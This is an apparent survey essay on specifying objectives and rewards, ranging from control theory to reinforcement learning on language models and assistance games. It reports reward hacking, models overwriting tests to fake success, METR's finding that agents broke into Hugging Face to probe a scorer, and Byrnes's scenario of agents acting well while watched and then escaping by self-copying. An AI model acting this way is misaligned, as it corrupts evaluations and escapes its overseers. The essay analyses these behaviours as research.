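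where V is the number of possible tokens, U gives each of them probability 1/V, and p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. With two possible tokens, the measure is 0 when the probabilities are equal and about 0.51 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. It is the same whichever token has the 0.9, so the reward doesn't depend directly on whether the answer is right.

They also tested voting, in which the model answers each problem several times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. The table shows the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after training on mathematics problems with each reward. The first two tests cover mathematics and the last covers programming.

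| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Match with the stored answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Match with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

On mathematics, self-generated rewards worked nearly as well as rewards based on the correct answers. They can do so only where the model's confidence, or the agreement among its answers, already correlates with being right. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. In a vote among 65 attempts, the right answer wins about 95% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins that often, and training makes the model more consistently wrong.

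The confidence reward is also open to reward hacking. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence, around step 100 the learner began appending an easy, already solved problem to its answers. Its confidence score rose and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model changed along with the learner.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *No Free Lunch*. They trained several models on self-certainty and two related measures of confidence, and accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and the models' reasoning improved only a little. As training went on, words such as "but" and "wait", which often mean a model is reconsidering a step, became rarer. Models that had already learned to follow instructions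 gained little. It is still unclear whether the benefit can last, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) proposes using the confidence signal only where several comparisons support it.

If accuracy peaks at step 20, somebody has to know when to stop training, and they can't use the confidence score to tell because it keeps rising. The researchers found the peak by testing the models on problems with known answers. They had removed the correct answers from the training reward but still needed them to decide whether training had worked.

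### Rewards from a coin flip

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and removed all information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points.

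This looks like a learner that improves with no objective. Even if most of the rewarded answers were right, that couldn't explain the improvement. The training method, GRPO, scores each answer relative to its group's average, so most of the penalised answers would be right too.

Shao and colleagues attribute the result to a bias in GRPO and an existing tendency of the model. GRPO limits how far the probability of a token can move in one round of updates, for example to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain at most 0.002. They argue that this limit, called clipping, favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28% of the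 others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%.

If accuracy with and without code had each stayed the same, the higher share of answers using code would still have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed improvement. Without clipping, code use and accuracy no longer rose in the same way, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

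The effect did not appear in most other models. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the habit or used code badly, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues write in the 2026 revision of their abstract that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Other researchers have disputed both the explanation and the size of the effect:

- Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out that all policies earn the same average reward when rewards are random, so the true policy gradient is zero. Two algorithms that follow this gradient left accuracy flat. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.
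- Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 disappears if the untrained model is queried without its usual chat format.
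- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping bias is too small to be a useful learning signal. They report gains from random rewards in Llama models too, which memorised Qwen test problems can't explain.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also notes that the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended.

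How far the model has been pretrained also seems to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies random and correct rewards to successive pretraining checkpoints of a model. The earliest checkpoints barely improve with either, later ones improve with correct rewards, and some runs with random rewards reach high accuracy, but only from still later checkpoints.

Random rewards come close to the counterexample sought in the first section, because they don't rank the answers. But they don't reliably produce what the designer wants, since the outcome depends on the model and sometimes on the seed. Pretraining had also made some ways of answering more probable than others, by rewarding predictions that matched human text. And the researchers needed the answers to MATH-500 to know that writing more code was an improvement. When OLMo2-7B-SFT, another model in the study, used code, its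 answers were right about half as often as when it didn't, so using code more often would have been harmful.

### Every controller is optimal for something

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman's inverse problem is to determine whether a given controller is optimal for some cost, so that an observer can describe it as pursuing an objective. He answered it for linear plants in 1964. According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), not every stabilising controller is optimal for a meaningful cost.

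Take the plant dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −kx, which stabilises it if k is greater than 1. Suppose the cost is qx² + u² added up over time, where q is the weight on deviation. As with the small plant in the first section, the best achievable cost from x has the form Px². Along the best path, this remaining cost falls at exactly the rate at which the controller incurs cost, so

0 = minimum over u of [qx² + u² + 2Px(x + u)].

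Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −Px, so P is the gain k. Substituting this back gives

q = k² − 2k.

A gain of 3 is therefore optimal for q = 3. A gain of 1.5 also stabilises the plant, but it requires q = −0.75, which makes deviations from zero reduce the cost. With that weight, the gain of 1.5 is optimal only among inputs that bring x back to zero. Without that restriction, applying no input is better, because x grows and the cost falls without limit.

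*Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022), for example, allows such weights. If we require q to be positive, though, we can test the claim that a controller is optimal. An optimal gain must be greater than 2, so the plant stays stable even if a fault cuts the gain in half. A gain of 3 passes this test, but a gain of 1.5 fails because halving it to 0.75 makes the plant unstable.

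If any cost is allowed, we learn nothing about a controller by calling it optimal. The cost (u + kx)² is zero when u = −kx and positive otherwise, so every gain k is optimal for its own version of this cost, even a gain of 0.5, which lets the plant run away. The matching loss in imitation has the same formula, but that loss was informative because the expert's gain was fixed before anyone fitted the copy. Here the observer reads k off the controller and writes it into the cost, so no behaviour could contradict the description.

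Saying that a controller minimizes a cost function is informative if the form of the function is restricted. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that, for a quadratic cost of a fixed form and a long enough finite task, only one set of weights on the state fits a given closed loop. An observer who finds those weights learns something about the controller, but not whether anyone chose them.

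The universal stabiliser can end with a gain that is optimal for a cost nobody chose. With a = b = 1 and a gain that starts at zero, the final gain k satisfies k² − 2k = y₀², where y₀ is the plant's starting value. That gain is optimal for a cost that weights deviation by q = y₀². If the plant starts at 1, the final gain is optimal for q = 1. If it starts at 10, the final gain is about 11, which is optimal for q = 100. An observer could truthfully report that the second controller weights deviation a hundred times as heavily as the first, although the designer built the same controller both times and never chose a weight.

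## How hard is it to write a good objective?

The observer in the last section worked out an objective from a finished controller, but a designer has to choose the objective first. The online text *What is optimal and robust control?* notes that the customer sometimes supplies the cost function, and otherwise the engineer chooses one to reflect the customer's requirements. Control theorists have long doubted whether engineers can do this well.

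### Doubts among control theorists

Lotfi Zadeh, who later founded fuzzy logic, warned fellow engineers in *What is optimal?* (1958) against making "a fetish of optimality". According to a summary of the editorial in the magazine Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015), an engineer finds an optimal system by picking one performance criterion, deciding which systems are acceptable in design and cost, and taking the one that scores best. Zadeh objected that a single criterion leaves out everything else that matters. Keeping several criteria separate might be more suitable, but it is harder to manage. For decisions under uncertainty, he thought engineers could perhaps expect only a rule that marks out a set of good designs. In 1963 he found optimal control theory unduly restrictive, according to IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine (2018).

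Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, write that once computers could calculate optimal controllers quickly, designers tried one cost function after another until they got a controller they judged good. They quote two engineers who admitted that the real criterion was the judgement they applied along the way. Obermayer and Muckler conclude that optimal control gives the engineer a new duty, to define optimality mathematically, which "he can only imperfectly fulfill". They call the choice of cost function arbitrary and subjective, and suggest instead starting with a given controller and finding the cost functions for which it is optimal, which is Kalman's inverse problem from the last section.

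In the best-known attack, *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) consider a different problem, the use of quadratic costs to keep an industrial plant near a steady state. They argue that such control is usually not feasible and can have serious defects when it is feasible.

Bernhardsson and Åström cite this critique in *Control System Design* and illustrate a serious defect with an example from a textbook on optimal control. An aircraft flies through gusts, and the controller should reduce the accelerations y_f and y_a at its front and rear. The first design minimises the average of y_f² + y_a² + 0.2u². This leaves a resonance at about 1.5 radians per second, so the second design adds a weight of 4 on each of two state variables and raises the weight on u² to 1. The resonance becomes much smaller, but a 5% change in the plant's gain now makes the loop unstable. The objective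 has no term for tolerance of such changes. As the last section showed, an optimal gain can be halved without making the loop unstable if the controller measures every state variable. That guarantee doesn't hold here, because this controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

### Why engineers choose weights anyway

Engineers who use quadratic costs often acknowledge that choosing one takes judgement. The textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* says that a quadratic cost is rarely the true design objective. The true objective often can't be expressed mathematically, and when it can, engineers usually can't solve for the best controller. The chapter recommends calculating controllers for a dozen or more combinations of weights, which takes a few hours, and keeping the one whose response comes closest to the design objectives.

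The argument for choosing weights is that the alternatives are worse. An engineer could instead directly choose the poles of the closed loop, which determine how fast and how smoothly it responds. But with six state variables and two inputs, there are 12 gains to choose and only six poles, so infinitely many controllers have the same poles. The engineer also may not know where to place the poles for an unfamiliar plant. Chen, in *Linear Quadratic Optimal Control*, adds that a cost function makes the desired performance explicit, whereas pole placement leaves it implicit. MIT's *Deterministic LQR* (2010) also praises the method for focusing the designer on performance, but warns that relating the desired response over time to the cost function is sometimes difficult.

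Choosing a weight is also safer than choosing a gain directly. In the small plant from the first section, every positive ρ gives an optimal gain between 0 and 1, and all of these gains are stable. A bad ρ therefore makes the controller sluggish or wasteful, whereas a bad gain can make the deviation grow at every step. This protection depends on using the plant model to compute the gain from ρ, so a model-free designer who tries out gains directly doesn't have it.

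Bernhardsson and Åström give a rule of thumb for choosing the first weights, called Bryson's rule, which divides each squared quantity by the square of its largest acceptable size. If the heated room may be 2 degrees off and the heater may deliver 5 kilowatts, the cost is x²/4 + u²/25. Multiplying by 4 gives x² + 0.16u², so ρ is 0.16. The designer only has to state two limits, one in degrees and one in kilowatts.

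The right weights can depend on the plant. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a damaged actuator. An engineer who knew about the damage would put a higher weight on using that actuator, so weights fixed in advance may be wrong even if the engineer's wishes never change. The paper suggests recalculating the weights with a function f whenever the estimate of the plant improves. But the designer has to supply f, and a model-free controller has no plant estimate to give it.

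Some methods openly treat the weights as settings to tune. Tyler and Tuteur (1966), in *The use of a quadratic performance index to design multivariable control systems*, call them "actually the design parameters". In *On cost design in applications of optimal control* (2021), the designer first fixes the best achievable cost from each state, then tunes the weight R on control effort. Together, these choices determine the weight on deviation. For the plant dx/dt = x + u and a best achievable cost of 4x², the gain is 4/R and the weight on deviation is 16/R − 8. Raising R from 1 to 1.6 lowers the gain from 4 to 2.5 and the weight on deviation from 8 to 2. Deviation then counts 1.25 times as much as effort, instead of eight times. The designer chooses R by judging the resulting behaviour and may never ask which ratio is right.

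### Rewards that favour a crash

Reinforcement learning researchers choose rewards in much the same way. Knox's slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, present two studies he worked on. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reviewed 19 papers that train simulated cars and worked out the complete reward function for ten of them. Nine of these ten papers lacked details of the task, which Knox and his colleagues had to get from the papers' authors.

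The strongest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison give the crash a higher total. This mistake is easy to make. If a car earns 1 point for each stretch of road and loses 1 for a crash, driving four stretches and then crashing earns 3 points, while staying parked earns 0.

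A reward that passes this test can still lead the learner to take too much risk. Suppose arriving earns 10 points, parking 0 and crashing −50. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so the learner should set off. It should stay parked only if the chance of a crash exceeds one in six. To make it stay parked when the risk is one crash per million trips, the designer would have to subtract about 10 million points for a crash. One published reward gives 1 point for crossing an intersection and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each time step. Even without the time penalty, crossing would score better on average than waiting whenever the chance of a collision was below one in eleven.

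Many of these rewards also include hints, which give credit for behaviour that the designer expects to help, such as staying near the middle of the lane. Adding hints is called reward shaping, and 13 of the 19 papers did it. Of the eight of these that fully documented their rewards, none separated the hints from the reward for the task itself, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

Knox uses a grid to show how hints can change the task. If each step towards the goal earns 1 point and every other step earns 0, an agent ten steps away collects 10 points by walking to the goal. If it steps forwards and backwards instead, it can collect a point every two steps indefinitely. The potential-based shaping described earlier would take the point back on each backward step. A reward of −1 per step until the agent arrives avoids the problem, because the total is minus the travel time. Knox advises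 specifying how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them.

Discounting can distort a good reward too. With ten time steps per second and γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away loses 90% of its value, and a collision one minute away counts for about 0.2% of a collision now. Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the objective when a task has a natural end, even if the learning algorithm uses it.

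### What experts do when they choose a reward

Eight researchers told Knox and his colleagues how they had designed their rewards for driving, and all eight had used trial and error, which means writing a reward, training an agent, looking at its behaviour and revising the reward. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested many reward functions in a small simulated world where an agent walks between food and water. The agent should be fed for as much of the time as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function was tested with different learning algorithms and settings. The best function differed from one setup to another, and the functions' rankings in different setups had little or no correlation. A reward function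 chosen by trial and error may therefore suit only the algorithm used in the trials.

They then asked reinforcement learning experts to design rewards for this world, and 68% of them overfitted their reward to the training setup. One expert tried a reward that scored an average of 138,092 with a particular algorithm, but chose another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. More seriously, 53% submitted rewards whose best possible policy does poorly when food and water are 15 steps apart instead of five, a problem that a better learning algorithm can't fix.

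Of the experts, 83% had ranked the states by how desirable they were and given each a number. One chose 1 for an agent that is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for one that is only hungry, −0.35 for one that is only thirsty and −1 for one that is both. The learner adds these numbers up over time, so a sensible-looking ranking can favor an agent that never eats. For example, an agent that walks back and forth might be satisfied 40% of the time, only thirsty 30% and both hungry and thirsty 30%. It is fed 70% of the time, but its average reward is 0.4 − 0.105 − 0.3, or just below zero. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats gets 0.3 per step.

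These figures show that rewards are hard to write even when an agent has only two needs, but the experts also lacked a good way to check their work. Knox sketches one, though he stresses that it is not yet an established practice. The designer lists the few outcomes that distinguish success from failure, combines them in a simple formula, and tunes the formula until it ranks outcomes, including risky ones, as the designer would.

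*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani et al., 2025) turns such a check into a number. A person ranks a set of behaviours, and a program compares that ranking with the one the reward implies. If the two rankings agree on eight of ten pairs and disagree on two, the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The designer can calculate this without knowing the correct reward. But the score covers only the ranked behaviours, so if they were all careful drives, it would not show that the reward favours a crash.

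### Automatic design needs a score of its own

Software can take over the trial and error. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how a score depends on the weights, uses it to pick the next weights to try, and updates it with the result. *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization* (Marco, Hennig and colleagues, 2016) used this method to tune a robot arm that balances a pole. The researchers defined beforehand how each experiment on the robot would be scored.

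The small plant shows how such a search changes the weights. Suppose the designer wants ρ = 1 and believes that b = 1, but the actuator is weak and b is 0.5. With ρ = 1, the design formula gives a gain of 0.62 and a true cost of 2.64. A search that measures the true cost finds a gain of 0.78, which lowers the cost to 2.56. The formula still assumes b = 1, so it gives that gain only with ρ = 0.36. This lower value compensates for the error in the plant model. The designer's preference is still the ρ = 1 used to calculate the true cost, and the search can't find that value.

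Other methods use other scores:

- Born and Kai (1975), in *Optimal Control Theory (OWEM) Applied to a Helicopter in the Hover*, call the choice of weights a major difficulty in practice and calculate them from a measure of the helicopter's total damping.
- Choi, Kim and Turner (2026), in *An Algebraic Method for Optimizing the State, Control, and Terminal State Weight*, choose the weights that bring the final state closest to zero. They say that engineers still typically choose weights by experiment and iteration.
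- Lanzon and Cantoni compute the performance weights and the controller together. The designer specifies the set of possible plants and says in which frequency regions performance matters most.

These scores are shorter than a full set of weights, but each one leaves things out. A small final state doesn't show how much fuel the controller used to get there. The quadratic cost is also a summary, and *Multi-Objective Design of State Feedback Controllers Using Reinforced Quantum-Behaved Particle Swarm Optimization* (2016) criticises weight-selection methods for using only this cost and ignoring overshoot, rise time and settling time. An engineer can easily name these three quantities, but a faster rise often brings more overshoot, so someone has to decide how much overshoot to accept for a faster rise.

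Language models can write reward functions. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes several reward functions as programs. The system trains an agent with each reward, scores the agents and prompts GPT-4 to improve the best reward. The rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. *DrEureka* (2024), a successor for real robots, adds safety instructions to the prompt.

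Eureka relies on a separate score for the task, such as how far a robot has walked. Such a score is often much easier to state than a reward an agent can learn from. If the task is to open a door, a person can check whether the door is open. But a new agent almost never opens it by chance, so it also needs rewards for approaching the handle and turning it. The language model writes these intermediate rewards in place of a person. For driving, the task score still has to weigh arriving late against a small risk of a crash, and if nobody specifies that tradeoff, the language model's choice is only a guess.

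### When an objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when an objective omits something that people value. They describe the world by a set of quantities, each with a minimum. People always prefer more of each quantity, but resources are limited, and increasing any quantity uses more resources. The machine's objective includes only some of the quantities and always increases with each of those. They prove that if the machine's optimisation converges, every omitted quantity ends up at its minimum.

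The proof idea is that if an omitted quantity were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it and spend the freed resources on a quantity that the objective mentions. That would raise the objective, so the machine had not finished optimising.

Suppose a factory divides ten units of effort between output, s₁, and maintenance, s₂. Its owner values √s₁ + √s₂, but the objective is s₁ alone. The factory starts with two units on output.

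| Output s₁ | Maintenance s₂ | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Optimising the wrong objective helps at first, because the factory was neglecting output. After the halfway point it does harm, and the owner ends up 29% below the best value. If the owner valued ln s₁ + ln s₂ instead, the loss would grow without limit as maintenance approached zero.

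A rough weight does much less damage here than an omission. If the objective is √s₁ + 0.5√s₂, which gives maintenance half its proper weight, the split that maximizes it is 8 and 2, and the owner loses only 5%. So a designer who knows that something matters should include it even without knowing how much.

Omitting a quantity from the objective can be harmless when the theorem's conditions don't hold. The omitted quantity may not compete with the others for resources, or it may improve along with them, as exhaust emissions fall when a car uses less fuel. A constraint can also protect it. If the factory has to spend at least five units on maintenance, the objective s₁ gives the owner the best split. The machine may also have too little control over the omitted quantity to reduce it.

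Many control objectives fail another condition because they have a target, beyond which more isn't better. If the factory needs six units of output and gains nothing from a seventh, it has no reason to take the remaining four from maintenance. The controller for the occupant who never saw the fuel bill also stopped at a gain of 1, which already removed the whole deviation. A target limits the loss but doesn't make it small, since her cost under that controller was still almost ten times the minimum.

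### Cheating in language models

Developers of language models often use tests as the objective, which can lead to the reward hacking described earlier. The essay *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a model that can get a high score by replacing the tests with a command that always reports success. It also argues that a penalty for lying works like a penalty for getting caught, so a capable learner would come to avoid only the lies that its overseers detect. This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental result.

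Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026, it put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, but the 24-fold range shows how much an evaluation can depend on that scoring rule. In August, METR reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked.

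Some goals leave much less room for cheating. In a board game, a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise makes the average total reward equal to the probability of winning, as Knox points out. A proof checker that works correctly accepts only valid proofs, however the model found them. The mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but doesn't have to anticipate every bad proof.

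Developers can also make tests harder to exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, and stricter instructions also lowered it substantially for some models. But a model that can't see the tests can't use them to find honest mistakes. Neither hiding tests nor tightening instructions helps when the tests leave out something the user wanted.

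## Can feedback correct an objective that is wrong?

A designer who can't write a good objective at the outset needs a second feedback loop to correct it later. The cruise controller in the first section compensated for an error in the plant model, but when its driver set the wrong speed, it held that speed. The equation for the basic loop shows why.

### Better control of the wrong thing

Suppose the controller multiplies the error r − y by one number, and the plant multiplies the resulting input by another. The product of the two numbers is the loop gain L. Let d be the disturbance, meaning the output that would result if the controller did nothing. Then y = L(r − y) + d, and collecting the terms in y gives

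y = L/(1 + L) r + 1/(1 + L) d.

With L = 99, only 1% of the disturbance reaches the output, but so does 99% of the reference, including 99% of any error in it. The two fractions always add up to 1, so a designer can't shrink one without enlarging the other. (In a real loop, L is smaller for fast signals, so these figures apply to slow or constant ones.)

Take a room that stays at 10°C without heating. The occupant is comfortable at 20°C, but someone has set the thermostat to 23°C.

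| Loop gain L | Room temperature | Distance from the setting | Distance from comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.75°C | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 21.70°C | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 99 | 22.87°C | 0.13 | 2.87 |

Because the setting is wrong, the strongest controller, which comes closest to it, ends up furthest from the temperature the occupant wants. The weakest controller gets close to that temperature only by luck, because the cold it fails to keep out happens to offset the error in the setting.

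A biased sensor has the same effect, as it did for the universal stabiliser. If the thermometer adds a bias n to every reading, r − n replaces r in the equation. With the correct setting of 20°C, a thermometer that reads 3 degrees too low results in exactly the temperatures in the table.

An error in the plant model matters much less. If the designer expects L to be 99 and the real plant makes it 50 or 200, the output is still between 98% and 99.5% of the reference.

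An evaluation signal that drifts away from what it is meant to measure acts like a biased sensor. A constant offset does no harm in extremum seeking, because it doesn't move the optimum. But if a sensor slowly fouls in a way that depends on the input, the apparent optimum can move away from the true one. If it moves by 0.01 per second, a loop with a time constant of 1 second is 0.99 from the true optimum after 100 seconds. A loop with a time constant of 100 seconds is only 0.37 away, because it has followed the apparent optimum less closely.

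### Adding a second loop

The occupant of the overheated room can turn down the thermostat. This creates an outer loop that adjusts the reference the inner loop follows. If she lowers the setting each day by half the amount by which the room feels too warm, the room with L = 99 is within a tenth of a degree of comfort after five days. She doesn't need to know whether the setting or the thermometer was wrong. Researchers who revise a reward by trial and error are also running an outer loop, in which they judge the results themselves.

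An outer loop works only under three conditions:

1. Its signal carries information about the true aim. If the occupant has a fever and feels one degree too warm at 20°C, the room ends up at 19°C. The outer loop has a reference of its own, and it reproduces errors in that reference too.
2. The signal arrives before the damage is done. If the occupant's reports take two days to reach whoever adjusts the thermostat, correcting half of each reported error still works, but correcting 80% makes the temperature swing further each time. And if a single error is enough to cause an explosion, no later correction helps.
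3. The inner loop doesn't distort the signal. A heating company that is paid for a low number of complaints can fix the heating or stop answering the phone.

Russell gives an example of such distortion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Algorithms that select content for social media typically maximise clicks or something similar. He argues that they learn to manipulate people into becoming more predictable in what they click on. If so, the clicks no longer show what people wanted before the algorithms began to influence them.

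Where the conditions hold, an outer loop greatly reduces how much the designer must state in advance. An objective fixed at the start has to rank outcomes in situations nobody has imagined, including ones that future technology will create. Continuing feedback lets people judge those situations as they arise. This is a good argument for feedback, but it assumes people will recognise what they want when they get there. A driver who takes a wrong turn usually knows which city she is going to, but people giving feedback often work out their aims along the way.

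A planning machine that maximises its current estimate of what people want also has a reason to stop anyone from changing that estimate, because the changed machine would do worse as measured by the current estimate. Assistance games are designed to remove this reason.

### Keeping the machine uncertain

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that only the human knows. Both players know the prior probability of each value of θ. Because they share the reward, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot to learn, although R has no term for either.

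For example, a household robot might have to decide whether to throw away a pile of papers. Throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner if she wants them gone and −10 if she still needs them. Leaving them where they are is worth 0. The table shows the expected value of acting at once and of asking her first.

| Robot's confidence that she wants them gone | Act at once | Ask, if she is always right | Ask, if she is wrong 20% of the time |
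|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot never does worse by asking an owner who is always right than by acting at once. Russell reports the more general result that a robot uncertain about human preferences never loses by letting itself be switched off. But if the owner makes mistakes, asking helps only if her error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that has become confident therefore stops deferring to her, which is harmless only if its confidence is justified.

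The robot's uncertainty is useful only if it has someone to ask. Russell points out that if no further evidence can arrive, the robot can average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed objective. In the example, a robot that is 60% confident and can't ask throws the papers away. An assistance game differs from the standard model in that information about preferences keeps arriving while the machine runs.

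Uncertainty also offers some protection against harmful omissions like those in the factory example. According to Russell, a robot that is uncertain how people value some feature of the world will generally avoid changing it. If nobody had mentioned maintenance, a factory controller of this kind would tend not to cut it to zero.

The designer still has to supply the set of possible objectives and the prior. If a heating controller considers only ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, it cannot learn that an occupant's ρ is 100, whatever the occupant does. It may even assign more probability to ρ = 1, because that value fits the occupant's behaviour better than 0.01 does. For this reason, Russell's result that such a robot never has negative value to people comes with assumptions about the prior. Assistance games reduce the specification problem, because stating a range of objectives is easier than stating one,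 but the range has to include the correct objective.

They also assume that the human knows θ, and in the original game θ never changes. Ten years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective and that both players know the prior. Russell mentions extensions to people who are imperfectly rational or unsure of their own preferences. He lists changing preferences as an open problem, along with the danger that a machine will change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

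Finding the best strategies takes a lot of computation. The earlier method had to consider every rule that assigns the human an action for each possible θ. With five actions and ten possible objectives, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or nearly ten million, for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth without losing optimality by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. The new method also drops the assumption that the human is fully rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the human chose actions that taught the robot, and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

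When a robot serves several people, the question of how to weigh their preferences returns, and they have a reason to mislead it. Suppose one person wants 20°C, another wants 24°C, and the robot sets the average of what they appear to want. If the second person pretends to want 28°C, the robot sets 24°C. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which people first demonstrate their preferences through their own choices, and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. The incentive to mislead is weaker in this game because misleading choices lower that person's own payoff during the demonstration, just as the second person would have to sit in a room at 28°C to make the pretence convincing.

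### The "Era of Experience" dispute

Assistance games are mostly a theoretical framework. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a proposal closer to current engineering. They expect future AI agents to learn mainly from their own experience over months or years. They argue that human raters limit such agents, because a rater who judges an action before seeing its consequences will reject good ideas that nobody yet appreciates. They want rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's resting heart rate.

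No single measurement captures what a user wants, so they suggest two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward that a neural network computes from many measurements. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts the network. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might start out based on her heart rate, sleep and steps, and her later complaints would change how the network combines these measurements. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a similar division in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

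Silver and Sutton argue that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error, which they see as a safety benefit. In their example, an agent is told to make paperclips, and its reward would change in response to human concern before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them. They concede that this process gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

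The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes this in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He first describes how an agent could game individual measurements. An agent rewarded for the steps counted by a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes signs of human happiness, the agent could coerce people into displaying them.

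He then considers the two levels, which he reconstructs from what he calls a vague description. Suppose the upper level chooses among rewards that combine 100 measurements. If every combination in this "100-dimensional snake pit", as he calls it, leads a capable agent to behave dangerously, a sophisticated way of choosing among them doesn't help.

Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once agents plan well enough to treat being switched off or changed as an obstacle. Such an agent would behave well while watched and might copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed a problem, so the reward would reflect the mistake only after the copy had escaped.

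Byrnes's argument rests mostly on the claim that every combination is dangerous, which he supports with examples instead of a proof. Whether the claim holds also depends on what the agent can do. A fitness app that can only send messages can't force anyone to exercise, so a crude reward based on steps does little harm and a complaint soon corrects it. An agent that controls money and computers has many more ways to increase the same reward. Silver and Sutton's defence relies on people's distress reaching the upper level undistorted and in time, and they don't explain how to ensure this when the agent can influence those people. Byrnes's argument is stronger on this point, though his forecast that such agents will deceive their developers is less certain.

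He also limits his conclusion to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He thinks that today's language models inherit most of their behaviour from human text, so their apparent kindness is some evidence of how they will act. He suspects that a reward function without these problems exists, although nobody has found it.

### Alignment as a control problem

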